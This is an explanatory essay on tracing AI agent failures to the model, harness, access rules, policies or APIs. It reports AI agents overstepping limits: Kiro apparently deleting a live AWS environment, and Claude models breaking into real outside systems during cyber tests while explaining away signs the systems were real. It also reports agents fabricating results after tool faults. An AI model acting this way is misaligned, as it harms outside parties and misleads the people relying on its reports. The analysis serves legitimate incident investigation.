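# Finding the Cause of AI Agent Failures Across Models, Identity, Policy and APIs

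## The layers of an agent system and the faults each can produce

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The software sends the model a task, carries out the tool calls the model writes, such as a database search or a payment, returns the results, and repeats until the model produces a final answer. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and run internal processes.

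When an agent gives a wrong answer or takes a harmful action, the fault may lie in the model or in the accounts, access rules and application programming interfaces (APIs, the fixed forms in which one program asks another for data or action) that the request passed through. People suspect the model because it wrote the words the user read, and a fault in any of the other layers can make those words look like poor reasoning. An apparent model fault is a failure that looks like bad judgement by the model, whatever its real origin. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failure.

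A layer is a part of the deployment that can fail and that someone can change separately. An agent system has six layers: the model, the harness, identity, policy, the API and the infrastructure.

### The path of one request

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer in Ireland writes that order 70418 arrived broken and asks for her money back. The order exists and she is entitled to the refund, but the agent replies "no order found".

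Her message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. In this description, the model reasons over the context it receives and proposes the next step, while the harness determines what that context contains, which actions are possible and what carries over between steps. For the refund request, the harness assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools with their descriptions. If it cuts the order number while trimming the conversation to save space, the model starts work without information it needs.

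The tool list often comes from a separate server over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), permits a server to vary the list according to the caller's authorisation, for example by returning only the tools the caller's permissions cover. Access rules can therefore affect the agent's behaviour before the model generates any output.

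The prompt now reaches the model, which generates either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here an order search with the number 70418. The harness, not the model, turns this text into a real request and sends it on. Model faults include choosing the wrong tool, writing a wrong argument and misreading a result.

The request reaches the identity layer at the shop's order system. The agent identity is the account and credentials by which other systems recognise the agent, and the order system runs two checks on it. The first is authentication, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". According to NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, the caller proves that it possesses and controls something bound to an account, such as a password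 or a cryptographic key. The second is authorisation, which NIST defines as verifying that "a requested action or service is approved" for a specific caller.

The two checks fail differently. If the refund agent's key has expired, authentication fails and the order system rejects the request. If the key is valid but the account has no right to read Irish orders, authentication succeeds. Depending on how the order system handles partial access, it may then return an explicit refusal, or it may search only the orders that account can read and return an ordinary empty result.

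An agent also acts for somebody. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking the identities of specific users to the agents that act for them, so that somebody remains accountable for what the agent does. They note that MCP relies on the existing standards OAuth, which issues tokens that carry access rights, and OpenID Connect, which adds authentication to OAuth. The delegation chain is the record of who authorised whom, from a person through one or more agents to the system acted on. In the shop, it runs from the customer through the refund agent to the order system. A request can go wrong if the order system applies the agent's rights when it should apply the customer's.

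The next layer is policy. A policy decision is a recorded ruling, made outside the model, that allows, denies or limits an action. The shop might require a person's approval for refunds above a certain sum, or block customer-facing agents from archived orders. Policy and authorisation overlap, since many systems authorise a request by evaluating a policy. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that groups permissions, identities, policies, approvals and audit trails in one "governance and security" layer of the harness. That grouping works well for designing an agent but is too coarse for diagnosis, because correcting one account's rights and rewriting a rule that binds many accounts are different jobs, often done by different teams.

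A permitted request goes to the API of the order database, which runs the search and returns a response. The API and every other layer run on the infrastructure, which consists of servers, networks and storage. An infrastructure fault might be a lost connection or a database copy that is hours out of date.

The response travels back through the harness, and its form affects what information reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of developer documentation, separates two kinds of error. A tool error comes back as a result marked as an error, which the model reads and can respond to. A protocol error never reaches the model, so the harness has to handle it. A response can also be an empty list with a success code. If the list is empty because of a fault, this is a silent failure, one that raises no error, and the model has no signal that anything went wrong.

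Finally, the model turns the result into a reply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The refund agent makes the opposite error by denying that an order exists when the database holds it.

### Fault, error and failure

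Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as synonyms, and diagnosis relies heavily on the distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service delivered deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

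If the refund agent's account lacks access to Irish orders, the missing permission is the fault. It may stay dormant for months, until an Irish customer writes in. The empty list that enters the agent's context is the error, and the reply "no order found" is the failure. The error did not have to lead to a failure. If the model had passed the case to a human colleague, the customer might never have noticed a problem.

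Faults also spread from one component to another. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when a component delivers a wrong result, its failure is an external fault for the component that depends on it. The order system's failure puts a fault in the harness's input, the harness passes that input to the model, and the model's reply misleads the customer. Each team can truthfully report that its own part processed what it received. An engineer who examines only the model finds a bad output and may not trace it back to the order system.

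A rule can be at fault even when every program follows it exactly. If a policy blocks the archive and the refund agent needs it, the fault is not in the policy software. According to Avižienis and colleagues, when a system breaches a security policy, the system may have failed or the policy may describe the intended requirement badly. Correct operation therefore has to mean doing what the deployment was meant to do, not just following its rules.

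### Four causes of "no order found"

At least four separate faults could produce the refund agent's reply.

The model may have mistyped the order number, writing 70481 for 70418. No order has that number, so the database correctly returns nothing.

The API may have ignored a filter. The model requests order 70418, but the order system ignores the order number and returns its first page of recent orders with a success code. The customer's order is not on that page, so the model reports that it found no match.

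The agent's account may lack access to orders from the customer's region. The number is right and the search runs properly, but the records it searches exclude every Irish order.

A policy may instead have hidden the right search tool. For example, the order is in an archive, but a rule has removed the archive search from the list of tools the model receives. The model uses the only search available, which covers recent orders. The result is accurate for those orders but misses the archived one.

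| Cause | Layer at fault | What the model received | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped order number | Model | An empty list | Have the harness compare the number in the tool call with the customer's message before sending it |
| Ignored filter | API | A page of other people's orders | Restore the filter, and make the API reject any condition it cannot apply |
| No access to the region | Identity | An empty list | Give the agent's account read access to that region's orders |
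| Hidden search tool | Policy | An empty list, from the wrong search | Amend the rule so that the refund agent can search the archive |

In three of the four cases the model received the same empty list, so nobody could tell those three apart by reading its final reply.

A repair for one fault may not fix another. A more capable model would mistype fewer numbers, but it still wouldn't find Irish orders through an account that cannot read them. Wider access would fix that regional problem, but if the real cause was a mistyped digit, it would leave the mistake in place and give the agent access to more customer records. A retry helps if the model happens to type the number correctly the second time, but it fetches the same useless page if the API always drops the filter.

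The layer where a fault is fixed can also differ from the layer where it starts. The mistyped number comes from the model, but the practical fix is a check in the harness. Chen and colleagues explain that base models are expensive to retrain or replace, whereas developers can edit the prompts, tool descriptions and code around them.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, make a similar comparison using a failed tool call. The agent may have invented an argument, the external API may have been unavailable, or the agent may have received a malformed response and had no check on its inputs. They attribute the invented argument to the agent and the unavailable API to the agent's environment, and they classify the malformed response as mixed. They argue that labelling all three "tool failure" would obscure both the diagnosis and the remedy.

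The harness complicates matters further because the same model behaviour can produce different symptoms under different harnesses, as *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found. A check on order numbers would make the mistyped digit stop the run with a visible error, instead of letting the run end in a polite and confident denial.

### Root cause and the last visible mistake

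The root cause of a failure is the first departure from correct operation that led to it, and it belongs to the layer where it arose. Agents often make mistakes and then correct them, so the first mistake in a run may not be the cause. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. If the refund agent first searches for the wrong number, notices, searches again with the right one and still gets an empty list, the typing mistake did not cause the reply.

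*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) turns the idea into a test. A step contains a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success, assuming all earlier steps stay the same and all later steps are correct. The earliest such step is the origin of the failure.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the symptom, the point at which a failure becomes visible, from the cause, the earlier step that made it inevitable. In conventional software the two are often close together because a program that hits a fault tends to stop and report it, whereas an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that an agent may fail silently, and that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. By then the model has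 written several plausible sentences that build on the error, and the last of them is the easiest to blame.

Some methods build that bias into their rules. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for auditing search agents, instructs its annotators to choose the critical step from the assistant's own messages, not from system, user or tool messages. That rule suits a study of how agents conduct searches. But an annotator who applied it to the refund agent would have to pick one of the model's messages, even if the account had lacked access from the start.

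Shen and colleagues define a prefix value, V(hₜ), as the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes from the history of its first t steps. They estimate it by restarting the agent many times from that point, and they place the cause of a failure where the value drops. This works well for the mistyped number, because the value drops at the tool call that contains the wrong digits. For the missing regional access, there may be no drop. If the agent has no other way to reach the order, V is zero before the first step and stays at zero whatever the model does. The transcript then contains the symptom but not the cause, because the first departure happened when an administrator set up the account, perhaps months before the customer wrote. An investigator has to look outside the run, at the account and the rules in force, and test each layer separately.

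## Deciding whether a failure belongs to the model

Investigators who look beyond the transcript often find more than one fault. For example, an account may have had too much access, and the agent may also have used it carelessly. Someone then has to decide which fault to call the cause, and that decision determines which team makes the repair and sometimes who pays for the damage.

### Agentic, non-agentic and mixed failures

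Li and colleagues' October 2026 taxonomy includes written rules for this decision. A failure is agentic if it results from avoidable behaviour by the agent, and non-agentic if it results from external conditions outside the agent's direct control. Annotators may call it mixed only if both kinds of cause materially contributed or the evidence does not point to one dominant source.

When a failure develops over several steps, annotators code it at the stage where the defect entered if the evidence shows that stage, and otherwise at the first observable sign. For example, a misunderstood goal that leads to a wrong final answer counts as a failure to interpret the goal, even though the user saw only the answer.

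A failure that Li and colleagues code as "agentic" may not be caused by the model. One of their examples is an agent that keeps retrying a failed tool call and ignores the error message. The remedies they suggest are retry limits, monitoring and recovery logic, which a developer would normally write into the harness. The non-agentic category is just as broad and includes expired credentials, changed APIs, broken servers and badly formatted input. The coding rules only separate an agent from its environment, so an engineer still has to find which layer caused the failure.

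Li and colleagues applied the taxonomy to two collections. The first came from GitHub, where about 7,000 search hits yielded 467 issues and proposed code changes that described at least one qualifying failure. These produced 1,196 failure episodes from 229 repositories. An episode is a fragment of evidence about one occurrence of one fault. The second held 397 records of failures described in research papers.

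| Source of failure | GitHub episodes | Literature records |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 618 (51.7%) | 271 (68.3%) |
| Non-agentic | 568 (47.5%) | 100 (25.2%) |
| Mixed | 10 (0.8%) | 26 (6.5%) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the source labels for the literature came partly from a language model and people did not review all of them.

The most common type of failure on GitHub was that of an external API or tool, with 315 episodes (26.3%), compared with 2.8% in the literature. Misuse of a tool by the agent came second on GitHub, at 14.9%. Most of the GitHub episodes (771) arose while an agent was carrying out an action, such as calling a tool or running code. Of these, 61% were non-agentic, meaning the agent was not at fault.

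A small check suggests that the labels help with repair. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of those 771 episodes and found a visible fix in 17, which is too few to prove much. Developers had fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent. Of the seven agentic failures, they had fixed four in the agent itself and three by changing configuration, a software framework or documentation.

### Reported failures and failures in use

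To find out how far the labels depend on the person applying them, a second annotator coded 150 of the GitHub episodes and 80 of the literature records without seeing the first set of labels. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of one means it is perfect. For the source label, kappa was 0.71 on GitHub and 0.79 on the literature.

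A kappa of 0.71 leaves a fair amount of disagreement. If both annotators used the three labels in about the same proportions as the whole GitHub collection, they would agree by chance on about 49% of episodes, and this kappa would mean that they agreed on about 85%. They would still differ on roughly one failure in seven, even after practising with the same written rules. The agentic and non-agentic totals differ by only 50 episodes, so another annotator could plausibly reverse their order.

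A larger obstacle to reading these figures as failure rates in deployed agents is that a collection of bug reports doesn't show how many tasks the agents attempted. Developers also report some faults more readily than others, since a timeout or crash is easy to notice and document, while a poor choice during planning may leave no sign. Li and colleagues accept that execution problems show up more readily in public issues than some internal decisions do, and their search terms included "timeout" and "crash". A silent failure like the refund agent's "no order found" would probably never reach GitHub, because nobody would know anything had gone wrong.

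The evidence is also old for this field. Three of the four groups of GitHub searches ended in May 2025 and the last in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Li and colleagues later took 69 failure records from studies published between July 2025 and September 2026, and 68 fitted an existing type. That supports the categories but does not show whether the proportions still hold. The safest conclusion from the GitHub split is that both kinds of failure are common enough that an investigator should not assume either one at the start.

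### Why so few failures count as mixed

Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub episodes are mixed, probably in large part because of how Li and colleagues prepared the data. Before anyone assigned a source, a language model split each issue or code change into steps that contained a single fault, and people then checked the boundaries. Of the 467 items, 301 produced more than one episode. If an agent fails to check a malformed API response and the split turns this into two episodes, one is counted as non-agentic and the other as agentic, and neither is counted as mixed.

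The definition of a mixed failure also keeps the number of them low, because annotators look first for the side with primary responsibility. How they apply it depends on how much care they expect of an agent. When the refund agent looked up an order, the order system ignored the order number and returned a page of other people's orders. An annotator could call this non-agentic because the API dropped the filter. Another could call it mixed because a careful agent would have noticed that none of the orders matched the one it had asked for. An annotator who expects enough care could hold the agent partly responsible for almost any fault in the environment, because the agent might have caught it. Almost any mistake by the agent could likewise be blamed partly on the environment, because a stricter one could have stopped it.

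The literature records have a mixed share about eight times as high under the same definitions. Some of that difference may come from the language model's labels, but it also suggests that the share depends on how people describe and divide failures. At a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 150 episodes would contain about one mixed case, so the kappa score is almost no evidence of whether annotators can agree on what is mixed.

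The 0.8% is therefore better evidence about the coding procedure than about how often failures are joint. This does not mean that most failures are joint. Measuring their share would require annotators to code whole incidents before anyone divided them, and Li and colleagues leave even the count of failures that span several stages of a task to future work.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

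A dispute over one outage shows how the rules apply to a whole incident. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer was interrupted in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their spending.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

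Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

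The two accounts agree on much of what happened. In both, the interruption occurred in December and affected a tool that customers use. Both also have an engineer using Kiro, as Amazon did not deny that AI tools were involved but called it a coincidence. Both say that access was too broad and that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on.

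They disagree about the scale of the event, which Amazon called brief and extremely limited, and about a second incident. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in a separate outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Internal records could settle all these points, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its report on the cause.

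The remaining disagreement is about whether Kiro's action counts as a cause, and more facts would only partly resolve it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the misconfigured role is non-agentic because the agent did not set its own permissions. The deletion is agentic if Kiro could have avoided it. That depends on what the engineer asked for and whether Kiro had any sign that the environment was live, neither of which is public. The incident is mixed if the deletion was avoidable, because both sides contributed, and also if nobody can tell, because the evidence is then underdetermined. Amazon's own description would make the incident non-agentic.

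The procedure used for the GitHub data could have given yet another result. A report of this outage contains two faults, a role with excessive permissions and a destructive change. If the procedure split the report into single-fault steps, it would add one episode to the non-agentic total, one to the agentic total and none to the mixed total.

### The but-for test

The but-for test is one way to examine such disputes. A factor is a but-for cause if the failure would not have happened without it. Legal scholars use the test to establish factual causation, and FindLaw describes it as the most common intuitive criterion for doing so.

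A failure can have two but-for causes. Suppose that a failure Y requires both a fault A in the environment and a fault B in the agent's behaviour, so that Y = A ∧ B. Removing either fault prevents the failure, so evidence that one mattered does not rule out the other.

If the Financial Times account is right, at least three factors pass the test in the AWS case. The system would have refused the deletion if the role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm if Kiro's plan had been less drastic. Requiring a second engineer to approve the change would probably have stopped it too. Amazon's conclusion that the cause was access control and "not AI" therefore does not follow just because access control was a cause.

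Amazon argued that any tool or person could have produced the same result. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that in this case an AI agent made it. Kiro's action is still part of how this outage happened, because a fault that many kinds of user could exploit does no harm until one of them does. Amazon's argument is stronger against the claim that AI tools make such outages more common. Amazon said that it had seen no evidence of that, and a single incident cannot test it. Someone would have to compare how often engineers and agents with the same permissions make destructive changes.

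The answer to a but-for question also depends on what replaces the removed factor. "Without Kiro" could mean that an engineer does the same job by hand, and then the environment might or might not have survived. It could also mean that Kiro runs but makes a smaller change, and then the environment would have survived. People who disagree about whether AI caused an outage may have different replacements in mind, so a finding needs to include the replacement to be useful.

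Critics call the test too inclusive, too restrictive or both, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It includes too much because many ordinary conditions pass it. For example, the deletion would not have happened without electricity in the data centre. Courts deal with this by applying further tests to decide which factual causes create liability. Diagnosis needs a filter too, and the definition of a root cause provides one by requiring a departure from correct operation. This rules out a working power supply but not a role with broader permissions than anyone intended.

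A test that counts a fault as a cause only if repairing it would have prevented the failure misses causes when either of two faults would have been enough. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studied simulated payment systems in which messages to an automated agent arrived late or never. It distinguished conjunctive faults, which cause a loss only together, from overdetermined faults, each of which is enough to cause the loss. Repairing either conjunctive fault prevents the loss, but repairing only one overdetermined fault does not.

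The refund agent shows the second pattern if its account cannot read Irish orders and the model also mistypes the order number. An engineer corrects the number and still gets "no order found". She then puts the wrong number back, grants the missing access, and gets the same reply. Neither fault alone is a but-for cause, even though together they account for the whole failure. The remedy is to test combinations of repairs and look for the smallest one that removes the failure.

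Some researchers turn these patterns into grades. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, an auditing method for groups of agents and robots, use a measure from the formal theory of causation:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the smallest set of actions that must change together to prevent the outcome, and W is the set of other facts the analyst must hold fixed for that change to work. For two conjunctive faults, changing either one prevents the outcome, so each receives a grade of 1. For two overdetermined faults, both must change, so each receives ½. The grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to one, so they cannot justify a report that divides an outage into 70% identity and 30% model.

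An agent that uses a language model may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so the test must compare the probability of failure when the factor is present with the probability when it is replaced. Du and Chen estimate the difference by replaying an incident many times and report it with a confidence interval.

Whoever applies the test must also vary more than the agent's behaviour. Sharma compared several methods on 545 simulated episodes with known causes. One method could alter only the agent's steps. It had no way to represent a lost message, so it inevitably attributed every loss caused by the infrastructure to the agent. The simulated agents were fixed programs, not language models, but the limitation comes from the method's design and would apply to language models too.

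Some failures can't be traced to a single departure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and assigns such harm to the participating agents as a group. It also treats finding the responsible agent in a single-agent system as trivial. It is clear which agent acted when there is only one, but investigators still have to find which layer failed.

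### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed examination of a failure involving both its models and their test setup. During cybersecurity evaluations, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environments, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open to them. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's released products.

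In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic judged the three incidents then known to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about their situation, and Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for them to assume that real systems were simulated.

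In September Anthropic revised that judgement. It still held that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it now described the models' behaviour as misaligned. It said their reasoning was biased, because they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

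The change rested largely on experiments that restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence in front of it. If a false belief had been the whole explanation, better evidence should have changed the behaviour. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw its tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been during the incident. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was within the scope of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

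Such experiments are necessary because harmful behaviour alone does not reveal its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, observes that closer study of alarming actions has largely turned up benign explanations. In Anthropic's incidents, the initial benign explanation, that the models had false instructions, was only partly right. The instructions did affect behaviour, since Mythos 5 stopped when it saw unambiguous evidence and Opus 4.7 showed more restraint when it had hints about authorisation. But they did not account for how readily the models explained away what they had found.

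Both the misconfiguration and the choice of model appear to pass the but-for test. Anthropic judges that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also simulated the Mythos 5 situation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Changing the model thus greatly reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

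Both repairs are needed because correcting the misconfiguration would prevent a repeat of the four incidents but would not change how the model behaves when it has legitimate internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

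Press coverage tended to look for a single cause. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) described the models' flawed reasoning but traced all four incidents to the misconfiguration as their common root cause. The misconfiguration was the first thing to go wrong in the test environment, but the models' tendencies arose earlier, in training, where Anthropic looked for a single origin of the biased reasoning and did not find one. When two faults arise separately and then combine, each has its own first departure from correct operation, so the incident record should list two root causes, one in the infrastructure and one in the model, with a repair for each.

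Anthropic found fault with the models because its standard of conduct requires Claude to behave appropriately when other layers fail. That standard demands a lot of care from an agent. A company that expected an agent only to follow instructions could examine the same transcripts and find no fault in the model.

### Interests in placing the blame

The people who can best explain a failure usually have something to lose from the explanation. Du and Chen observe that when fleets of machines have accidents, the machine vendor, algorithm provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator all have reason to blame one another.

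Amazon held several of these positions at once, since it operated the service that failed, employed the engineer, and had built the agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company also sells Kiro by subscription and had set a target for 80% of employees to use it weekly. A finding of user error protects the product and places the fault in how somebody set up a role, rather than in the company's decision to let an agent act under it.

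Similar questions came up in March 2026, after a series of outages at Amazon's website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted code changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. The published reports do not establish whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing detail.

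Sellers of identity and access products have the opposite incentive to makers of models, because an outage blamed on excessive permissions gives customers a reason to buy better controls, while one blamed on poor reasoning gives them a reason to want a better model. Companies in neighbouring markets also use such stories. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, retold the Kiro incident on its website and drew attention to the risk in what engineers could do with the tool. These incentives don't make the diagnosis of excessive permissions wrong, and Amazon itself agrees that the role was too broad.

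A party's interest is a reason to check its account, and an account that goes against that interest deserves somewhat more weight. Anthropic's July explanation suited it because it sells models. Its September assessment damaged the reputation of its own products and rested on more evidence, but Anthropic still chose the experiments and interpreted the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

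Outsiders rarely get that much information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a proposal for better incident reporting, says that existing processes rely largely on public data, which leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active. For the Cost Explorer interruption, the public has a product name, a disputed duration and a description of one role. Amazon has not released the engineer's instructions to Kiro or the record of Kiro's actions.

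## API faults that look like bad reasoning

Customers could notice the Cost Explorer interruption because the tool stopped working. A silent failure gives no such sign, because the API reports success and returns data in the expected form.

### Success codes for unanswered questions

Web APIs attach a status code to each response. A code of 200 means the server handled the request successfully, 400 means the request was faulty, and 429 means the caller has sent too many requests. A server can still return 200 after ignoring part of a request. Some API designers choose this behaviour, known as lenient handling, so that one invalid parameter does not make the whole request fail.

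*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) demonstrates the problem with four calls to a commercial people-search API. All four searched for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and differed only in how the job level and company size were written.

| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
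| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned 200 with no error. The API's term for the job level is "vp", and it expects a comma in the size range. In the second call, the unfamiliar term matched nobody, so an agent could report that companies of this size have no vice presidents. In the third call, the server discarded the range because it contained a hyphen. The evidence is that the count is the same as for the call with no range. This count is almost six times the correct figure, but an agent that made only the third call would have nothing to compare it with.

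Whether the model is at fault for writing the unfamiliar term or the hyphen depends on how the API describes its parameters. Many APIs publish a schema, a machine-readable description of their parameters. If the schema lists the values a parameter accepts, a program called a validator can reject any other value before the request reaches the server. Li, Guo and colleagues call such a constraint machine-checkable. A prose-only constraint appears in a sentence written for people, so a validator can't enforce it. The people-search schema declared the job level as text, so "vice_president" broke no published rule. If a model is given the full list of accepted values and still writes something else, the mistake is the model's.

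### The differential probe

A single response cannot show whether the server ignored a filter. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore compare three calls that differ in one parameter. Call C is the base call, which leaves the parameter out. Call A adds a valid value, and call B adds an altered value of the kind a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym or a different separator. For each call they record a signature, sig, which consists of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five records. The comparison gives one of five verdicts:

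- The API rejects B, which is an honest error.
- sig(B) = sig(A), so the server understood the altered value correctly.
- B returns nothing although A returns records, which they call a silent empty.
- sig(B) = sig(C), so the parameter had no effect, which they call a silent drop.
- B returns some other result, so the server read the value as something else. They call this silent coercion.

In the people-search example, the first row of the table is call A and the last is call C. The two middle rows are versions of call B, one a silent empty and the other a silent drop.

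Live data make the comparison harder because results can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the researchers sent each base call twice to measure how much it varied. They also excluded any parameter whose valid value made no difference, because they couldn't tell whether the server had dropped the altered version. This removed 42 of the 135 parameters they tried, which may have included some that the server silently dropped.

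The researchers scored 219 altered values across 71 parameters from 27 vendors. Excluding values that servers interpreted correctly, constraints stated only in prose failed silently in 44 of 61 cases, while machine-checkable constraints produced an explicit error in all 111 cases.

All the calls went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through a single connection. Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor. The second figure therefore shows that a validator enforces what a schema states, but it is little evidence of how the vendors behave. A developer who calls the same vendors directly cannot assume that they would reject the same values. The 44 silent failures came from the vendors themselves, because those requests had passed validation.

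Li, Guo and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, a company that provides validation and stands to benefit from a finding that it prevents silent failure. They also sampled only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, so 44 in 61 is not an estimate for APIs in general. They then examined 2,501 public API descriptions from an independent directory to find out how widespread the conditions for silent failure are. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, although many of the rest, such as free-text search phrases, may not need one. About 40% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint only in prose.

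### What agents do with an empty result

The same researchers gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. The description of one parameter, a person's department, gave only one example, "executive", although the API accepted at least 17 values. On tasks that needed another department, all 88 calls failed silently. For two parameters whose descriptions listed the accepted values, only 9 of 178 calls failed. Adding the department list to the schema reduced the department failures to 0 of 89. Because the models stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the fault lay in the API's description.

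The researchers then let agents see the results and try again. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. In 11 of these (12%), the agent tried a different value before answering, but none of the 11 found any records. Li, Guo and colleagues treat this 12% as the failure detection rate. That probably understates how often agents suspected a problem, because it counts only retries and most of the answers contained some hedge. Even so, 41% of the answers told the user that no such records existed, and 12% gave an invented figure.

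Retries failed because the agents guessed synonyms that the API did not accept either. One tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" in turn and got no records each time. Another agent responded to the silent empty by removing the department filter and received 42.6 million unfiltered records. If it had reported that count as the answer, the error would have been the same as in a silent drop, except that the agent, not the API, had removed the filter.

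The probe cannot detect every misleading result. A car-search API described one parameter as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible but wrong listings. The researchers call this a semantic downgrade. The API answered the query correctly, so an investigator can find the fault only by comparing the query with what the user wanted.

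### Partial data and silent ingestion

An API can also return only part of the right answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents respond to this and eight other faults. The researchers built 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server, and broke one tool call in each run at a chosen point. Every task had another route to the answer. Four models produced 2,100 runs with a fault, and another language model compared each final answer with the correct one.

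An answer counted as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or stated that the data were unavailable.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
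| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

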